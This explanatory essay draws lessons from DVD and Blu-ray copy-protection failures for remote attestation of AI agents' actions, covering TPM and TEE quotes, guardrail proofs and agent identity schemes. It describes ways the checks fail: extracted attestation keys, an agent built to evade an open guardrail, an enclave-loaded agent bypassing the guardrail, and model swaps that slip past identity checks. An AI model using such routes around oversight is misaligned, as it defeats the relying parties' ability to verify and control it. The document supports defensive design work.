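# Lessons from copy protection failures for attesting the actions of AI agents

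## Copy protection, remote attestation and AI agents

Remote attestation lets one computer show another, over a network, what software it has loaded. A protected component in the first computer takes a short fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The second computer checks the signature and decides how to respond. A bank's server, for instance, might refuse a transaction if it does not recognise the fingerprint. Researchers and companies now want to use remote attestation for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders. The attestation would be proof that an approved model, in an approved set-up, produced a certain output or took a certain action.

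Copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM), is a set of technical measures that let a customer use a film, song, game or book but not copy it freely. It relied on hardware similar to that used for remote attestation, and both depend on hiding keys from the device's owner. Outsiders got past one DRM scheme after another, including those for DVD and Blu-ray. Much of that history is public, so it can help identify problems that might arise when attesting the actions of AI agents, though the two uses differ enough that some failures may not carry over.

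### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that have the same hash.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this document. The signature alone doesn't identify the holder, so the checker may also use a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular firm, person or device. Certificates usually come in a chain, where each one certifies the key that signed the next, starting from a root key that the checker already trusts, such as a chip manufacturer's. Revocation is the withdrawal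 of a certificate before it expires, typically because somebody has stolen the private key. It only helps if checkers consult the list of revoked certificates.

Anyone who steals a copy of a private key can make valid signatures with it, and inspecting a signature will not reveal whether the thief or the key's owner made it.

### Copy protection

*Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), describes the basic design of DRM. The seller encrypts the work, so that a copy of the file is useless without the key. The seller separately supplies a licence, which contains that key, encrypted under a second key unique to the user, and statements about what the user may do with the work. The player software decrypts the key, then uses it to decrypt and show the work. The seller has to trust that software to obey the statements in the licence.

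Ordinary encryption has a sender, a receiver and an eavesdropper, and the first two keep the key from the third. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, Cory Doctorow (2004), then working for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Microsoft's researchers that in copy protection the receiver and the attacker are the same person. Customers will buy a film on disc only if their player at home can unscramble it, so the seller must give them the scrambled film, the method of unscrambling it and the key, and hope they never find the key. Doctorow said that such systems are broken within minutes or days, rarely months, and blamed this arrangement rather than stupid designers or weak algorithms.

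"Minutes or days" is a campaigner's figure, but Anderson, who worked on software protection in the 1980s, describes a similar pattern with programs for personal computers. Vendors built in checks, such as a query to a dongle (a small device that the customer had to plug in). Hobbyists then removed the checks for fun and raced to publish the unprotected versions. Protection held up better when vendors put a critical part of the program where the customer could not copy it, whether inside the dongle, on a licence server or, later, in the cloud. Since the early 2010s most of the software industry has moved to the cloud. Customers subscribe to a program that runs at least partly on the vendor's machines, and "the issue of copy protection goes away".

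### Remote attestation

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Its *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an informational document and not a formal standard, sets out an architecture with three main roles. The attester is the machine whose state is in question. The verifier judges the information the attester supplies. The relying party acts on the verdict, for example by granting access or accepting a command.

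The attester has two parts. One runs the software of interest. The other, which has to be isolated from it, takes measurements, meaning hashes of the code or data that the machine has loaded, and signs them with an attestation key. RFC 9334 calls the resulting signed package "evidence"; in the hardware discussed below the common word is "quote". The attester sends the quote to the verifier, and the verifier makes three checks, which Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists compactly:

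- The signature must be valid under the chip maker's certificate chain.
- The measurement must match a reference value, the measurement that an approved build should produce.
- The nonce must be fresh. A nonce is a random number that the checker has just sent out and that the attester must include in the quote, so that an old quote will not do.

If the attester's quote passes the verifier's checks, the verifier issues a signed attestation result for the relying party. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester collects this result and can show it to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its quote to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier and waits for the result. In both models, the relying party needs to trust only one verifier, which deals with the different chip makers.

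The verifier, in turn, depends on the manufacturer, which typically issues a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device. This lets a verifier accept a machine it has not encountered before, but the certificate covers every genuine device of that make, regardless of where it is or who has it. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and that a verifier may therefore prefer to list individual machines in places it considers secure.

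A fresh nonce shows that the attester signed the quote recently, but the measurements in the quote may be much older. Many systems measure software only when it starts, then sign the stored values on request.

Five pieces of hardware come up repeatedly in this field:

- The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores measurements of the software a computer loads at start-up and signs them on request.
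- Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) isolates a part of a single program inside the processor.
- Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) isolates a whole virtual machine, the kind of software-defined computer that cloud customers rent.
- AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) does the same job on AMD's processors.
- NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which began with the Hopper generation, extend this isolation to the graphics processors that run large AI models.

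SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and the NVIDIA GPUs create trusted execution environments (TEEs), which shield a program from the machine's operating system and owner. A TPM shields only its own keys and records, and it relies on other components to send it measurements. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the NVIDIA GPUs must work alongside a processor that has TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. An attested AI system therefore generally depends on the secrets of at least two manufacturers.

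### A secret in someone else's hands

DVD players and attested servers both contain a secret key that a distant party relies on, even though whoever owns or holds the hardware may have a reason to extract it. Someone who extracts a player's key can unlock films and copy them, whereas someone who extracts an attestation key can sign any measurement, including one of software that the machine never ran.

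Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the user or owner of a device must not be able to extract its attestation keys and forge evidence with them. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's GPUs, the attackers include malicious cloud administrators with physical access to the machine. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture, and the key that signs the attestation report is derived from identities embedded in the silicon. The threat model excludes attackers who open the GPU package and probe the connections inside, on the ground that this is highly impractical, and for the same reason the GPU does not encrypt the memory inside its package. Makers of copy protection also had to judge how practical an attack would be.

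RFC 9334 describes a use case in which remote attestation serves as copy protection for a machine-learning model. A manufacturer sells devices that contain the model and wants to keep its details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device attests to its state.

The connection was already being discussed on 4 February 2003, when several subscribers to a cryptography mailing list argued over how to make copy protection work on an ordinary PC. The computer scientist Dave Farber had suggested that secure systems can host DRM, and that without them people would go on breaking DRM endlessly. Adam Shostack (2003), in *A talk on Intellectual Property and National Defense*, replied that a secure system would not be enough. The copyright holder would also need remote attestation, signed with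 a key that "can't be exported", to decide whether to rely on the customer's machine as its agent. It would need to know the software versions as well, because a customer could otherwise keep an old copy of the operating system with a known weakness. Shostack added that these measures were "needed to prevent me from tinkering" and were unnecessary for controlling one's own computer.

Peter Trei (2003), in the same thread, took this to mean that a PC would need a connection "back to Hollywood" before it could start. Two others explained why it would not. The more detailed account came from David Turner (2003), who described the TPM design of the time. The chip holds a set of registers, and software can change a register only by this rule:

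new value = SHA1(old value || input)

SHA-1 was the hash function then in use, though newer chips have stronger ones. The two bars mean that the chip joins the old value and the new input before hashing them. Each stage of the start-up process measures the next stage before running it. The final values therefore depend on every component and the order in which they loaded, and a program that loads late cannot erase the record of earlier components. When a remote computer asks for the platform's state, it sends a nonce, and the TPM signs the nonce together with the register values.

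The remote computer can then "seal" data to that state, so that the TPM releases the decryption key only while the registers hold the same values. *DRM with remote attestation* (Back, 2003) applies this to a music shop. The customer's machine attests to its software, agrees on a shared key with the music server, and seals that key to the machine's current state, including the operating system. The customer can later start the machine in any way, online or offline, but it cannot open the music if it is running different software.

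Turner also had an answer for people who expected hackers to defeat any such scheme. Turner thought hackers would defeat the first two generations, but that "the cost of a break will keep going up", as it already had for the chips that people soldered into games consoles to play copied games. Doctorow took a different view a year later, dismissing the idea of locking the secrets into the PC's circuit board because one skilled person can extract a film and everybody else can download it. That argument is strong for films but applies less well to attestation keys. A stolen key is useful to a cheat only while verifiers accept it, and the cost of extraction may matter much more for such keys.

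Others objected to the purpose. Seth Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the EFF, granted that the new hardware gave users some security, but warned that it also let third parties enforce policies on people's computers against their wishes. A notice of the paper on the same mailing list, Shankar N's *Seth Schoen posts paper on "trusted computing"*, included the complaint that attestation did not distinguish between protecting owners from attack and protecting a computer from its owner, who became "just another attacker or adversary". That is a serious complaint for a person with a home PC. But when the owner is a company that has made promises about its AI system, the people relying on those promises may want the computer protected from its owner.

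### What an AI agent consists of, and who would want proof

An AI agent is built around a model, which in practice is a large file of numbers called weights. The operator gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before any task begins. The agent also has tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, and ordinary code that passes text between the model and the tools, sets limits and keeps records. The agent's configuration is everything other than the weights that shapes its behaviour, including the settings that control how the model picks its words. The same weights can behave quite differently with a different system prompt or an extra tool, so an outsider might ask for proof of the agent's configuration as well as its model.

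Operators already log what their agents do, and they can sign those logs. But the software that writes the log is the software under suspicion, as Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. If an operator tells a regulator that it runs a particular audited model, and somebody then swaps in another, the log can be complete and correctly signed and still describe the wrong system. The signature proves that the record came from a key the operator's software holds, but not what that software was. Sokolov compares such a log to one written by an aircraft's crew, and an attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. Linking the log to the attestation takes a further step, output binding, in which Sokolov puts a hash of the action's recorded outcome and a fresh nonce inside the signed quote.

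Bicakci gives the example of a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency cannot publish the model and the scoring rules, because applicants would tailor their applications to them. A rejected applicant may still fairly ask whether the agency used the model and rules it declared, although this kind of proof would not certify that the score was fair. As a commercial example, Bicakci reports that Microsoft runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

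Governments may soon ask as well. On 20 November 2026, Representatives John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chair two US House committees, released the findings of an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The report, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee, notes that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The twelve recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026).

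A contractor subject to such a rule would need a way to show what it runs. A bill of materials is an inventory, and a contractor with something to hide could leave an item out. An attestation could connect the inventory to a running machine, using hashes to identify the models. Renaming a model doesn't change the hash of its weights, but even slight further training does. A list of forbidden hashes would therefore miss most adapted versions of a banned model, so a government that wanted to use attestation would probably have to list the models it allows. The contractor would then be vouching for itself with a key inside a server it owns or rents.

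## What an attestation says about an agent's action

A contractor that attests its servers wants the government to conclude that a given action came from the approved agent. That conclusion depends on at least seven claims, and a quote may support some of them but not others.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Genuine hardware signed the quote | The signature and the maker's certificate chain |
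| The machine loaded this code | The measurement, compared with a reference value |
| The machine loaded these weights | The measurement, if it includes a hash of the weights |
| This configuration applied | The measurement, if it includes the system prompt, tools and settings |
| This output belongs to this input | A hash of both, which the program places in the quote |
| The evidence is fresh | The nonce |
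| Somebody authorised the action | Nothing in an ordinary quote |

The hash of input and output goes into a short field in the quote reserved for the program's own data. Sokolov notes that this field is called report data in SGX and qualifying data in TPM quotes. The hardware signs whatever the program puts there unchecked, so a program could write in the hash of an answer that no model ever gave. But if the measurement matches the reference value, the reader knows which program filled in the field and can look at its source code to see how. Similarly, a measurement can show that the machine loaded a certain weights file, but only the source code shows that the program used that file to produce the answer. So someone the relying party trusts must have read the code.

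Deployments tend to leave the weights and the configuration out of the attestation. The measured code usually reads the weights from a data file after start-up, so a start-up measurement misses them unless the code hashes that file. Sokolov calls this step an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources on how to identify agents, goes further, stating that every current mechanism authenticates a "container", such as a token or a certificate, and that none covers the weights, the system prompt or the intent behind the agent's next step.

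"Every" is too strong, because the same survey describes a proposal that writes a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identifier, and the Microsoft service that Bicakci describes has a policy naming the approved model and system prompt. But the claim is probably right in general, because many organisations do not yet give agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations do so, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services.

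### An agent that approves an invoice

Suppose a cleaning firm sends a company the same $4,800 invoice every month. An agent running in a TEE reads the invoice, compares it with the contract and returns a decision. The company's payment system is the relying party and, for simplicity, also the verifier. It pays only if the decision comes with a valid attestation quote.

The payment system first sends a nonce, n. The agent's program takes the invoice and the contract as its input, x, and obtains a response, r, such as "approve, $4,800". It then computes a commitment:

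d = Hash(x, r)

The program asks the hardware for a quote that contains n and d. The hardware adds m, the measurement it took when the program loaded, and signs all three values together. The payment system receives x, r and the quote, and makes four checks:

1. The signature leads back to the hardware maker's root key.
2. m equals the reference value for the approved build.
3. n is the number that the payment system has just sent.
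4. Hashing the x and r that arrived gives d.

Each check catches different substitutions:

| What somebody substitutes | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| A quote from ordinary software, with no genuine chip behind it | Signature |
| Agent code without its spending limit | m |
| Last month's quote | n |
| "Approve" where the agent answered "reject" | d |
| An invoice for $48,000 where the agent saw one for $4,800 | d |
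| Another model | m, but only if m covers the weights |
| A laxer system prompt | m, but only if m covers the prompt |
| A false invoice, before the agent sees it | None |
| An agent that has no authority to approve invoices | None |

The nonce is essential here because the invoice never changes. Last month's x and r are identical to this month's, so last month's d is still correct, and without n the payment system could pay twice on one approval. The hash also has to include the input, because if the program computed only Hash(r), and r was just the word "approve", the quote would fit any invoice the company received.

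A false invoice passes the checks because the agent did receive and approve it. A payment the agent had no authority to approve also passes, because the hardware has no record of who may spend the company's money. The company could include a manager's signed mandate in x, which would tie the mandate to the decision, but the payment system would still have to check that the mandate was valid and covered the amount. All four checks also assume that nobody has stolen the attestation key.

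### Proving that a safety filter ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working system of this kind, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. It is meant for cases where a developer offers an agent as an online service and advertises a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that breaks its rules. Users can't tell whether the guardrail ran. An open audit of the whole agent is unrealistic because the developer doesn't want to publish its system prompt.

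This design makes the guardrail public and keeps the agent private. An open-source wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper. The TEE loads the wrapper and computes its measurement, m. The wrapper loads the developer's agent, as a secret input, only after this measurement. For each user's message x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, obtains the response r, and requests a quote containing m and d = Hash(x, r). The user can compute the expected m from the published code, then check the signature, m and d offline.

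Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and answer people in chat apps. They used GPT-5.1 as its language model and Amazon's AWS Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. The certificate chain for Nitro Enclaves ends at Amazon, so users rely on Amazon both to measure the code correctly and to protect the signing key. Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a small language model, classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Loki, a fact-checking tool, picks out the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence about them.

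They then tampered with the system in three ways:

- They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, and m failed to match in all 10.
- They changed a random byte of the quote in 100 trials, and the signature failed in all 100.
- They changed the response shown to the user in 100 trials, and d failed to match in all 100.

Correctly implemented cryptography should produce perfect scores, and Jin and colleagues present the tests as a check on their implementation. They did not test attacks on the hardware or on the outside services that the wrapper called, or attacks by the privately loaded agent.

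The TEE slowed things down by 25 to 38%. A response took about 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1 on one set of questions and 2.4 instead of 1.9 on another, and a fact check took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. These percentages are rough because the times varied a lot (the 2.8-second average was ± 1.7 seconds). Producing a quote added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. These delays don't matter much for a chatbot or an agent that approves invoices.

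Cost is more of an obstacle. The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), while the small ordinary machine that can otherwise run OpenClaw cost $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month). Jin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to memory, because the enclave needs a bigger machine to hold the guardrail's entire software environment, including a Linux kernel. An operator whose agent already needs a big machine would presumably pay a much smaller premium.

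The language model ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called GPT-5.1 over the internet and called Llama Guard the same way, through a service named OpenRouter, so neither model's weights were part of m. Jin and colleagues point out that the published code specifies which services the wrapper calls, that the wrapper can check a service's certificate to confirm it has reached the real one, and that users can decide whether to trust it. That is reasonable, but the attestation then establishes less than the system's name suggests. With Llama Guard, the quote shows that the wrapper sent the text out for a verdict and applied its rules to the reply. If the service had run a different model, the signature, m and d would all still have passed.

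The design keeps the developer's agent private by placing it inside the enclave but outside the measurement, so a user learns nothing about the system prompt. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge a security risk. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing m. They suggest letting the developer load only non-executable text, such as prompts, at that stage.

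A guardrail can be wrong even when there is proof that it ran. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged as unsafe were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims but recognised only 61% of the true ones. A malicious developer can also study the guardrail, which is open source, and make the agent evade it. In the researchers' example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. They warn against advertising the system as "proof of safety", and recommend that users ask for proof of a guardrail that the research community regards as best practice.

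The public demonstration proved less than the full design does. It ran the agent on Telegram, where other people could ask it to attest an answer. The model requests the quote as one of its tools, and the quote covers the response but not the user's question, so someone shown the quote could not tell what question the agent had been answering. In the published example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent advises against it and adds that the attestation contains its exact response. The attested wording differs slightly from the wording in the chat, perhaps only because the example was shortened for print, but a user who trusted the agent's claim and never recomputed the hash would not notice a difference of any size.

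The checks that Jin and colleagues describe also don't include a nonce, so an old proof would pass them again if the question and answer were the same. This hardly matters for advice about savings, but a proof for the monthly invoice would need a nonce.

### Binding an action record to a quote

Sokolov's experiment deals with freshness and authorisation, the two claims that Proof-of-Guardrail largely leaves aside. It starts from a signed record, which Sokolov calls an action evidence package, that lists an agent's action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. Sokolov wanted to tie this record to the state of the machine, so that nobody could keep a valid quote and attach a different outcome to it.

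The test ran on a single workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated start-up filled four of the TPM's registers with measurements, one of which stood for the model. The software then applied output binding, with a fresh nonce, to the recorded outcome. A small program acted as the verifier. Sokolov ran four cases:

- With the machine in its approved state and a fresh nonce, the signature was valid and the registers matched. The verdict was "Attested".
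- With a different value in the model's register, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched. The verdict was "Contested".
- With an old quote offered in answer to a new nonce, the freshness check failed. The verdict was "Expired".
- With a forged outcome attached to the genuine quote from the first case, the hash did not match, and the verifier rejected the quote before reaching any verdict.

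A reviewer rates the action separately as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, using only the action record and the operator's rules, and then pairs that rating with the verdict on the machine. Sokolov tested three of the nine possible pairs, all with an authorised action, and considers "authorised" with "contested" the most interesting. In the invoice example, this would be a payment within the agent's limits, with all its paperwork in order, that came from a machine running the wrong model.

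An emulated chip accepts the same commands as a real one and returns the same kinds of data. The experiment therefore shows that the parts of the protocol work together and that the checks distinguish the four cases, but not that a dishonest operator would fail them. An emulated TPM keeps its attestation key in the computer's ordinary memory or storage, where the owner can copy it. The owner can also load whatever register values the verifier expects. Sokolov describes the result as "a feasibility demonstration on emulated hardware, not a hardware-rooted guarantee".

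The experiment took other shortcuts. It represented the model with a made-up label instead of the hash of a model file, and its action record was synthetic. The verifier did not examine a manufacturer's certificates, so the experiment did not test whether genuine hardware signed the quote. Sokolov adds that a language model often picks its words partly at random, in which case a third party could not confirm the outcome by running the model again. The quote links one outcome to one machine state and does not show what else the model might have answered.

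### Checking the model, the tools and the system prompt

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) describes a scheme for requests between agents at different organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents. An agent's credentials can also list its approved model and tools and a hash of its approved system prompt. Every request must carry a signed report of what the agent is currently running, which the receiving organisation compares with the list. Nguyen and Husain looked at several open-source tools for governing agents and found none that let an outside organisation make this comparison.

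The idea was tested in a simulation of eight organisations, each with agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid, although the attacks involved only two of the organisations. There were 14 kinds of attack, and most were tried 75 times, using five language models, five wordings and three repeats. The defences were switched on one at a time, first signing keys, then certificates, then the checks on the agent's set-up, and finally rules about what an agent may do.

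The results for a swapped model are the clearest evidence that an identity check is no substitute for a measurement. The simulation stopped none of the attempts to run an agent on a different model when it used keys and certificates, but stopped all of them when it checked the model. Replacing the model does not change the agent's key or certificate, and the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did its assigned task, so its behavior did not reveal the swap. Checks also raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100% for an altered system prompt and from 81% to 100% for a tampered web-search tool. Without the checks, those attacks failed only when the language model happened to refuse.

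These scores are better evidence of where to put the check than of how hard it is to defeat. Nguyen and Husain explain that the simulation's checks ran in the same process as the agent, and only once, when a request first arrived. The checks compared the running model with the approved one, compared the search tool by its module and function name, and hashed the system prompt. They did not measure the program itself or the machine it ran on, and they did not cover agents further along the chain. The software Nguyen and Husain released does use signed reports, but the agent's own host writes them. It can expose an unapproved change on an honest host, though a compromised host can report anything. Nguyen and Husain say that a TPM or TEE could strengthen the scheme and that the prototype has neither.

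Proof-of-Guardrail used real attesting hardware but measured neither the model nor the prompt. Agent Trust Infrastructure checked both, but without attesting hardware, and Sokolov used stand-ins for both the model and the chip. None of the three measured real weights with real hardware. Nothing in these papers suggests that it can't be done, and the Microsoft service may well do it, but the published experiments on agents have not yet tested all the claims together.

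Nguyen and Husain also show why authorisation needs its own check. In one case, an organisation asked another to record that a student had graduated. The request came from a known agent with a valid certificate and an approved set-up, so it passed those checks. A separate rule, which forbids outside requests to change an organisation's records, stopped it when the receiving agent tried to write to the database. Across all trials, the rule raised the share of such attempts stopped from 16% to 71%. The share fell short of 100% because the rule applies only when the agent makes the particular call it covers.

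### Identity from a signing key

An agent can also identify itself with a signing key and no attestation. The operator creates the key, the agent signs its requests with it, and the recipient can verify that the sender had the key. The operator can change the model, the prompt or the code at any time and keep using the same key. If the agent that approves invoices worked this way, the payment system could verify whose agent sent the approval, but would have to rely on the operator's claims for everything else.

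Some companies' internal systems fall between the two. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, software that issues short-lived certificates to running programs. It first checks properties of the program, such as the hash of the software package it came from. The certificate is therefore based on a measurement, but the operator's own infrastructure makes that measurement, and an outsider sees only the certificate.

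The main attestation scheme on the public web is Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, and the website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in their draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, that a valid signature proves that someone with the matching private key signed the parts of the message that the signature covers. It does not establish who runs the agent, whether its purpose is harmless or whether anyone approved the request. They add that the protocol is meant for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, and that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another.

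The signature may not cover the action either. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the signature must cover the website's address, but it covers the body of a request only if the agent adds an extra field, because most automated traffic only fetches pages. An approval sent to a payment system would normally be in the body. Freshness is also looser than with a nonce chosen by the checker. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a nonce has been used before. There is no revocation, so an operator whose key has been stolen removes it from the published list, and each website keeps accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy of the list.

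Adoption picked up during 2026 but is uneven. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted the draft on 1 September. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its agent traffic, calls the practice experimental, and advises websites to use signatures in addition to older checks. Amazon's platform for running agents currently signs all their browser traffic with a single key, so the signature identifies the platform but not the customer whose agent is at work. Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, and few requests carried a signature by the end of that month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

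Websites also want to know whom the agent works for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper of 5 November, argues that agents hide their users from the sites they visit. Cloudflare wants open standards by which an agent can prove both its own identity and its user's, and it has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take proposals to standards bodies. Rijo (2026) points out in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the coalition's members are unnamed. Even if the effort fully succeeded, it would not establish what the agent was running.

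Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, through work with Cloudflare that became public in October 2025. In September 2026, the two card networks and Ant International launched a "Know-Your-Agent" framework for identifying and verifying agents that make purchases (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one of the many rival standards to win, because probably none will.

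Knowing an agent's identity does not tell a merchant whether to accept its order. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes this point about the web's new identity layer, which shows a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in. Some of the payment industry's newer work therefore deals with authorisation. In August, the payments firm Rain and about two dozen companies, including Visa and Mastercard, formed a group to standardise authorisation and other risk controls (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. The framework would let the parties to a payment find out what the consumer had authorised the agent to do (PYMNTS, 2026, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*).

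That works for a single agent acting for a single customer. But Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service involved trace the authority back to a person when a task passes through a chain of agents. A merchant at the end of such a chain could have a valid signature from the last agent and a valid attestation quote from its machine, and still not know whether the customer had agreed to the purchase.

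## How copy protection failed, from DVD to Ultra HD Blu-ray

The four checks on the cleaning firm's invoice all assume that nobody has stolen the attestation key. Film studios made a similar assumption about the keys that protected DVDs, Blu-ray discs and the cable to the television, and outsiders got past the protection in all three cases. For Ultra HD Blu-ray, the industry added remote attestation on PCs, but researchers defeated that too, using an attestation key taken from a single out-of-date computer.

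### Why one leak is enough

Four Microsoft engineers explained in 2002 why they expected copy protection to go on failing. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the means by which people share copied works, from file-sharing programs to burned discs and passwords sent by email. Their argument has three premises:

1. When a seller distributes a work widely, some fraction of users will have it in a form they can copy.
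2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

The first premise can hold even if almost no customer can defeat the protection. It is enough that an expert somewhere can, or that someone gets hold of the work before the seller has protected it. If a million people buy a film and the protection stops all but one in ten thousand of them, a hundred people can still copy it. Under the other two premises, their copies then spread, because nobody needs any skill to play an unprotected copy or pass it on.

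People can share the method of breaking a scheme, as well as the film itself. Someone who breaks one player can remove the protection from everything that player can open. If the same method works on every other player of that kind, the scheme has the weakness that Biddle and colleagues called "break once, break everywhere". In a scheme that resists this, what someone learns from breaking one player does not help them break another. Sellers wanted that resistance because they expected attackers to break individual players, but most commercial schemes of the time lacked it. Even a resistant scheme could not keep a popular film off the darknet, since one broken player is enough to release it.

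The argument covers works that a seller distributes to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. Biddle and colleagues excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which usually have few holders. They also thought goods sold to corporations were at less risk, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and will look for illicit copies on their own networks. Both exceptions apply even without better technology. A secret with twenty known holders is safer than a film with a million buyers under the same protection, because fewer people can try to break it and the owner knows whom to ask about a leak. A company's AI servers might fall under both exceptions, unless the company itself has a reason to cheat.

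Copy protection also works better when copies spread slowly. Biddle and colleagues wrote that even a sophisticated scheme would be ineffective if copies reached everyone at once, while even a weak one would work very well if people shared copies only within small, unconnected groups. Lawyers had recently brought down Napster, the service that made file sharing popular, by going after its central index, and Biddle and colleagues considered legal action the most powerful threat to the darknet.

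In 2002 there was less evidence for the first premise than its wording suggests. Biddle and colleagues observed that people had broken every copy-protection system for software so far. But they conceded that experience with DRM for music and video was hard to interpret, because little of the protected material was of much interest and the same material was available without protection. At the time, only the DVD's copy protection covered valuable material.

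### DVD and Blu-ray

DVDs used the Content Scrambling System (CSS). Outsiders broke it in 1999, according to *Copy-Protection Game Changes From Whac-A-Mole to Keep Away* (2007). Biddle and colleagues used CSS as their example of "break once, break everywhere". People spread the decryption code on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts, although the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

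The break came very soon after compression, storage and bandwidth had improved enough for people to share films over the darknet. So CSS may have survived its first years mainly because a copied film was too big to be much use. The break did not ruin the format. Three years later, Biddle and colleagues wrote that CSS-protected DVDs had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry".

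The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) followed in 2005, for Blu-ray and its rival, HD DVD. *Full AACSess*, a 2023 conference talk by Batori, describes it as a response to the failure of CSS, with features meant to limit the damage from a leaked key. Each film has a title key that unlocks it, and every licensed player contains device keys that let it work out the title key of any disc. If somebody publishes a player's device keys, the licensing authority can blacklist them so they won't open discs made afterwards. AACS also includes "traitor tracing", which lets the authority find out which player a leak came from.

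The designers of AACS published how it worked and relied on strong encryption and secret keys. Less than a year later, someone demonstrated an unlicensed decryption program that used keys from a software player. In early 2007, someone using the name Arnezami published a key that apparently opened every disc released so far, according to *AACS: Slow Start on Traitor Tracing*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

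The authority then used its blacklist, and the first round took about three months. Its agreement with manufacturers gave them ninety days' notice before it blacklisted their keys, so that they could update their products. A player's keys first appeared on the internet in February 2007, and the first discs to shut out the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May. On 17 May SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, released an update that could copy those discs. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted the others.

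The authority could identify that player and blacklist its key too, but only after another ninety days, during which every disc on sale could still be copied. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) estimated that even with a better agreement, each round would last at least several weeks because discs had to be mastered and shipped. Attackers could start on the next player without waiting. Batori reports that they kept finding new keys in places such as software updates and the PlayStation 3's built-in software.

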